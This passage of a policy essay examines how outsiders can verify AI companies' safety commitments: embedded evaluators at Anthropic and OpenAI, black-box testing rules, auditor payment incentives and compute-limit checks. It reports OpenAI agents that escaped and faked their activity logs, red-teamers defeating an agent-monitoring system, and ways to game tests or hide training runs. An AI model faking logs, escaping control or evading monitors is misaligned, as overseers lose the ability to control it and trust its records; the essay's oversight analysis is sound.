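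The G20 works by consensus and includes the United States, so a text that every member accepts may look much like the one from New Delhi. Fearon's model of international bargaining also suggests that the talks would be long. Britain could protect itself by drafting its bill now and announcing a date on which the bill will go to Parliament unless the Compact is in place. Developers and other governments would then know what would follow if the talks failed, and Britain would already have a bill ready.

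## What outsiders can verify inside AI companies

Britain wants its Compact to include independent checks, and the White House accord already asks each company to hire an outside auditor. How much outsiders can verify depends on where the evidence is. Anyone can read a published safety framework, but records of tests and incidents stay inside the company unless it releases them or someone has the legal power to demand them. An outsider has to examine the models and computers and talk to the staff to check whether a company is keeping to limits on training or on its use of unreleased models.

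### Documents, records and inspections

In 2023 Anthropic promised to define the fourth of its safety levels before it reached the third. In May 2025 it released Claude Opus 4 with third-level protections. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* compared versions of the company's policy and found that the current one gave general thresholds for the fourth level but not the detailed warning signs Anthropic had promised. The company replied that the 2023 version was out of date. Anyone can repeat this comparison, because Anthropic publishes old versions of the policy. But comparing documents only reveals changes in a promise, so it can't detect when a company breaks one it hasn't rewritten.

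Test records are harder to check. In a survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), OpenAI said that METR, Apollo Research and other outside testers had received early and final versions of its o3 model. Those testers can confirm their own part, but other people mostly have to rely on what OpenAI chose to publish. Outsiders also mostly have to rely on what OpenAI publishes about incidents. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reported that California's attorney general called the Hugging Face attack one of 80 incidents that showed a loss of control at OpenAI. Today the AI Office can demand test and incident records from developers that sell in the EU, and state attorneys general can subpoena such records during an investigation.

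An honest company's records can also be wrong without its knowledge. OpenAI's escaped agents faked parts of their activity logs. In October 2026, METR argued that developers should protect their monitoring tools as carefully as their most important security systems. A regulator that relies on logs needs some assurance that the AI could not edit them.

Only inspection can reveal how an AI company uses its models internally. Between July and October 2026, Anthropic finished training three models that it used itself but had not released, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. If the company had promised to wait 60 days before letting each new model help build the next, nobody could have checked this by studying its products, though METR could probably have done so from inside the company. The AI Office has the legal power to evaluate models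 but has not publicly used it.

### Testing a model from outside

Regulators can also test a model the way customers use it, without seeing how it works. *Incentive Aware AI Regulations* (Singh, Rodemann and colleagues, 2026) works out which rules a regulator could enforce with such tests alone. In its scheme, a company pays a fee to enter the market, and its test results determine how much it may earn there. The regulator tries to set the terms so that companies with failing models expect to lose money and those with passing models expect to make money.

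They prove that this is possible only if every random mixture of failing models also fails and the set of failing results includes its own boundary. Suppose a rule requires a model to refuse at least 80% of dangerous requests about biology and at least 80% of those about hacking. One model refuses 95% of the biology requests and 75% of the hacking requests, and another does the reverse, so both fail. But if the company sends each request to one of the two with equal probability, the service refuses 85% of both kinds and passes, although neither model has become safer.

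A rule about the average of the two scores would avoid this problem, but it would let a model that readily helps hackers make up for it by being strict about biology. If the regulator instead rejected every mixture of failing models, it would also reject some companies that honestly comply. Singh and colleagues note that long checklists often have this weakness even when a regulator could enforce each item separately. Their proof assumes that the regulator sees only the service's behaviour. An inspector who could see which models were running and test each one would not have to choose between these rules.

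### Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

On 15 October 2026, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* announced that the company had begun to give a six-person team from METR access similar to an employee's. The team has company computers, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reported that the team may not see customer data, legally privileged material or the design of the models. According to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, Anthropic withholds the design because evaluators may also work for its competitors, but says it will generally try to share such details when an assessment really needs them.

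METR can publish its findings on risks, incidents and the company's practices without Anthropic's permission. Anthropic can require it to remove information only in narrow categories that the two defined in advance. METR may then say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, provided it does not reveal what was removed (Infobae, *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado*, 2026).

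These terms are new. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was written under an earlier agreement that let Anthropic veto the whole review. Anthropic asked for no redactions, and METR did not change its conclusions. But a veto makes favourable reviews less informative even if the company never uses it, because readers cannot know whether an unfavourable one went unpublished. Some of Anthropic's other evaluators still work under such terms. SecureBio, for example, needs approval to publish its review of the company's assessment of chemical and biological risks.

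OpenAI announced its own programme on 16 November. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised in September that independent evaluators would get "employee-like access". The agreements are narrower than that:

- Apollo Research, which studies whether AI models deceive their developers, has six people at OpenAI for four months. They are testing four claims, including that training did not reward models for subverting their developers and that models have not tried to do so during internal use.
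- METR is looking for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward). METR had proposed a broader survey. The two have also agreed in principle on a second study, of OpenAI's monitoring.
- Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, has six weeks to assess the quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests. A longer study may follow in early 2027.
- Goodfire, a company that analyses the inner workings of AI models, will monitor training runs, mainly for the benefit of OpenAI's researchers.

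thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the agreements but notes that none of the four projects checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments. For enforcement, this is the most serious gap. A regulator could learn a good deal about OpenAI's models from these reports and still not know whether the company had broken a promise.

| | METR at Anthropic | The four assessors at OpenAI |
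|---|---|---|
| Scope | Risks, incidents and safety practices in general | Agreed questions, models and periods |
| Talking to staff | Employees may share most information freely | Apollo may talk to approved employees, and has to involve OpenAI before substantive talks with others |
| Right to publish | No veto, but Anthropic can require redactions in narrow categories | Apollo will publish two reports, with redactions of confidential information. Transluce cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally |
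| Who can end the access | Anthropic decides whether to keep the arrangement going, since no law requires it | Apollo's and Transluce's access ends after a set period, and OpenAI decides whether to renew it |

OpenAI has agreed not to redact a finding merely because it is unfavourable. However, Apollo cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can report the refusal. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, complained that no assessor can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). OpenAI answered that no standards yet exist for this kind of evaluation, that assessors can ask to meet other employees, and that it expects to deepen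 its relationships with assessors.

Anthropic compares its arrangement to bank supervision, in which governments place examiners inside the largest banks, but concedes that the parallel is imperfect. The main difference is that Anthropic and OpenAI choose their examiners and no regulator could make either company keep them, whereas a bank cannot choose its examiners or ask them to leave.

### What access has revealed so far

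METR's most important findings about Anthropic come from an earlier, separate project. Anthropic has set a threshold at the point where AI doubles the pace of its research. Rodriguez explains in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that, before reaching this threshold, the company plans to monitor everything that happens in its AI development and make its models harder to steal. In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic told the public that AI had sped up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2".

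*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) says that Anthropic's central estimate in the private report was just below 2. The company thought this was more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the overall figure exceeded 2. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private report. The public statement was literally true, but a reader would hardly have guessed from it how close the company was to its own threshold.

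From 12 August to 29 October, Anthropic gave METR benchmark scores for unreleased models, internal data on training, and interviews with researchers. METR neither requested nor received access to the unreleased models themselves. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. Benchmark scores had risen at 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable assumptions about the benchmarks gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. METR attributed roughly 80% of the acceleration to AI but described this figure as a subjective estimate.

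METR's companion paper, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), agreed that the models Anthropic had in mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but considered it plausible that they had already crossed the early warning threshold. Five days later, Anthropic stated in a securities filing that it had met the threshold. It said it based this on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress, not on observations of current models, so METR's work may not have prompted the statement.

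A regulator without this access could still have read the public August report, in which Anthropic wrote that it was less confident than before about being below the threshold, as SiliconANGLE noted. According to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, documents published with later models put the acceleration at 1.5 or more and then at about 1.7. But if the regulator had looked only at released models, it could reasonably have concluded that progress had jumped once, with the Mythos model, and otherwise continued at its old pace. The scores of unreleased models made a lasting acceleration more plausible. The regulator would also have had little basis for judging how much of the change AI caused.

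The public saw less than METR did, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, including its analysis of what might slow further progress. METR could disclose that there were redactions and which of its conclusions depended on them, but it wrote that readers had to rely on its judgement much more than would be ideal. A regulator in the same position could hardly build a case on the report, since a court would want to see the evidence.

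Even without redactions, no prosecutor could prove that a company had passed a limit of 2, because METR would not have been surprised if the true acceleration were as low as 1.3 or as high as 3. A regulator that relies on such a threshold should impose the extra duties once a company can no longer show that it is below the limit. This rule would have mattered in August, when Anthropic itself could not rule out that it had passed 2.

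Other kinds of access have had more practical results. In October 2026 METR reported that one of its employees and one from Redwood Research, another safety group, had spent three weeks trying to defeat OpenAI's system for monitoring its own AI agents, and had found several new weaknesses. A METR employee had done the same at Anthropic in March. METR also reviewed Anthropic's February risk report, for which it saw five passages missing from the public version and got answers to more than two dozen questions. METR (2026) agreed with the report's conclusion but found the evidence for it inadequate, and expected Anthropic to revise the public version. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* later took account of further evidence from the company.

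### Paying an auditor to look hard

An evaluator with access to a company may still have little reason to search carefully. *Both Eyes Open* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2023) models this problem for a proposal in which governments require AI companies to buy oversight from licensed private regulators. In the model, each regulator first decides whether to invest in good staff and tools. The companies see that choice and then decide whether to take safety precautions. If the regulator catches a company skipping them, the company has to slow down.

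Auditing deters carelessness only if it catches careless developers often enough. In a simplified version of the race between two developers, the prize is 100. If both are careful, each wins half the time and expects 50. A developer that skips precautions always beats a careful rival but has a 20% chance of causing a disaster that wipes out its gains, so without an auditor it expects 80. If an auditor catches it, it gets nothing, so it is better off being careful only if the chance of getting caught is above 37.5%.

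Suppose an auditor that invests can reach that level, and that investing costs it 1 for each company it oversees. An auditor that does not invest never catches anyone. If the government pays 3 per company, what the auditor earns depends on when the government pays:

| When the government pays | Auditor that invests | Auditor that does not |
|---|---|---|
| Always | 2 | 3 |
| Only when the auditor catches a careless company | −1 | 0 |
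| Always, unless the auditor missed carelessness that it should have caught | 2 | 0 |

If the government always pays the auditor, the auditor saves money by not looking. Paying for each catch, which Bova and colleagues call a bounty incentive, does not solve this. A good auditor scares companies into taking precautions, and it then earns nothing from those companies, however large the bounty. Bova and colleagues therefore recommend vigilant incentives, in which the auditor loses its payment only if the government finds that it missed something.

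This works only if the government discovers enough of the misses. If it discovers only one in five, an auditor that does not invest still expects to earn 2.4 out of 3, more than the 2 that a good auditor earns. To make investing worthwhile, the government would have to pay more than 5 per company or discover more than a third of the misses. Bova and colleagues therefore warn that private auditors cannot replace a government's own ability to monitor AI companies. Except where the harm to other people could be very large, they also advise against making the payments too generous, since auditors could then slow down companies whose work carries little risk.

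Today's evaluators do not work under any of these payment rules. METR reported in August that it had raised about $71 million in funding commitments in six months, so it probably does not depend on any one developer for money. But developers also give it access to their models and the tokens needed to run them, and an evaluator that displeases a company may not be given access again. Anthropic requires its evaluators to be financially and operationally independent, yet no evaluator can do this work without the company's cooperation.

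OpenAI reportedly considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, and thezvi likens Goodfire's project to contract work for OpenAI. Goodfire turned the offer down, which counts in its favour, but it still has a reason to stay on good terms with a possible buyer. The White House accord's auditors work for the companies they examine, so they could face even stronger pressure to stay on good terms with them.

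Reputation gives auditors some of the motivation that a vigilant incentive would. METR would lose much of its standing if a company it had called safe turned out to be hiding a serious problem. A government could strengthen this motivation by choosing the auditors, paying them from a levy on developers, and barring any auditor that missed a breach it should have found. The government would also need to check a sample of the auditors' work itself.

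### Checking limits on computing

Governments that distrust each other may find it easier to count chips than to judge safety frameworks. Training a leading model takes so many specialised chips that it is hard to hide. Suppose an agreement bans training runs above 10²⁶ operations and a chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second. A developer would need about 32,000 chips to reach that limit in 90 days. If each chip uses 1.4 kilowatts, including cooling, the site would draw about 45 megawatts, roughly as much as a small city.

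Some methods of checking a limit on computing power already exist. Satellites can photograph large data centres, power companies know how much electricity they use, and chip makers and customs officers have records of sales. Developers must notify the European Commission when a model reaches the AI Act's computing threshold. Some AI chips can also prove to an outsider what software they are running, though companies designed this feature to protect customers' data rather than to enforce treaties.

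These methods are much better at finding computers than at showing what they do. A data centre that trains a banned model may use about as much electricity as one that serves customers. Researchers have proposed chips that regularly save encrypted snapshots of a model in training, so that inspectors can later rerun a sample of the work and compare the results. Others have suggested monitoring the connections between chips, since training requires chips to exchange far more data than most other uses, or building chips that stop working without a regularly renewed licence. All of these proposals would need hardware that a suspicious government could trust, and no agreement between rival governments uses them yet.

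A determined developer could also make itself harder to find by training over a year instead of 90 days and dividing the work among ten sites. Each site would then need only about 800 chips and one megawatt, though the true number would be higher because training across distant sites is less efficient. A site of that size would look much like an ordinary data centre. This is one reason to track chips from the factory onwards, as inspectors track nuclear material, and to treat each missing shipment as a possible breach.

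METR was confident that faster growth in the computing used for training did not cause the acceleration at Anthropic, so even a perfectly verified cap on the growth of training runs might have left much of it unaffected. A cap on a company's total computing would restrict AI-assisted research more directly, because experiments and AI agents also need chips. But it would also restrict ordinary services to customers, so developers would resist it much more strongly.

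### Which rights to settle before granting relief

A developer has less reason to let inspectors in once a regulator has granted relief. The threat of withdrawing relief also works only if the chance of detecting violations is high enough, at least about 16% in the worked example of revocable relief. A regulator that grants relief before securing access may therefore never get the access it needs to make the softer terms hold.

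OpenAI's programme shows the risk of leaving the details of access for later. Altman made a broad promise in September, soon after the Hugging Face attack, and evaluators then had to negotiate over what it meant. Mikita Balesni, one of three safety researchers whom OpenAI later dismissed, said he had watched them bargain for small improvements in access that the company had already promised. OpenAI says it is providing deep access to sensitive tools and models. Even so, a regulator that had made a concession in return for "employee-like access" would have had trouble proving that OpenAI had failed to provide it.

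The most valuable right to put in writing is access to unreleased models, with the dates on which staff began using them, because published documents reveal little about internal use. Evaluators should also be able to interview employees whom the company has not selected. METR proposed private interviews, quick publication and openness about redactions the day before Anthropic announced its terms, and Anthropic has accepted much of this. A regulator also needs unredacted evidence and a guarantee that the company cannot replace the evaluators or end their access while the relief lasts. Neither company's arrangement provides these. A company that shuts the evaluators out early should lose the relief at once, without the regulator having to prove any other breach.

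Developers have a serious case for confidentiality. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. But he argued that publishing exactly what was driving the acceleration would show other companies how to go faster, which would worsen the danger METR had described (ETV Bharat, *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, 2026). The details are also commercially valuable, and companies have good reason to fear leaks. METR had two security incidents in 2026. In one, attackers stole a key to publicly available models, although METR believes they reached nothing sensitive.

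McCandlish's argument is much stronger against publishing the evidence than against showing it to a regulator. Bank examiners routinely see confidential accounts, and their agencies can act on them without publishing them. METR gives the AI Office technical assistance, but at present it cannot easily act as the office's examiner, because its team at Anthropic works under binding agreements and apart from METR's other staff. The office would have to ask Anthropic for the evidence directly. Regulators that want unredacted evidence will also have to protect it from the thieves and foreign governments that developers worry about. A small agency may need to build a secure reading room before a developer can reasonably hand over the files, or else inspect them on the company's premises.
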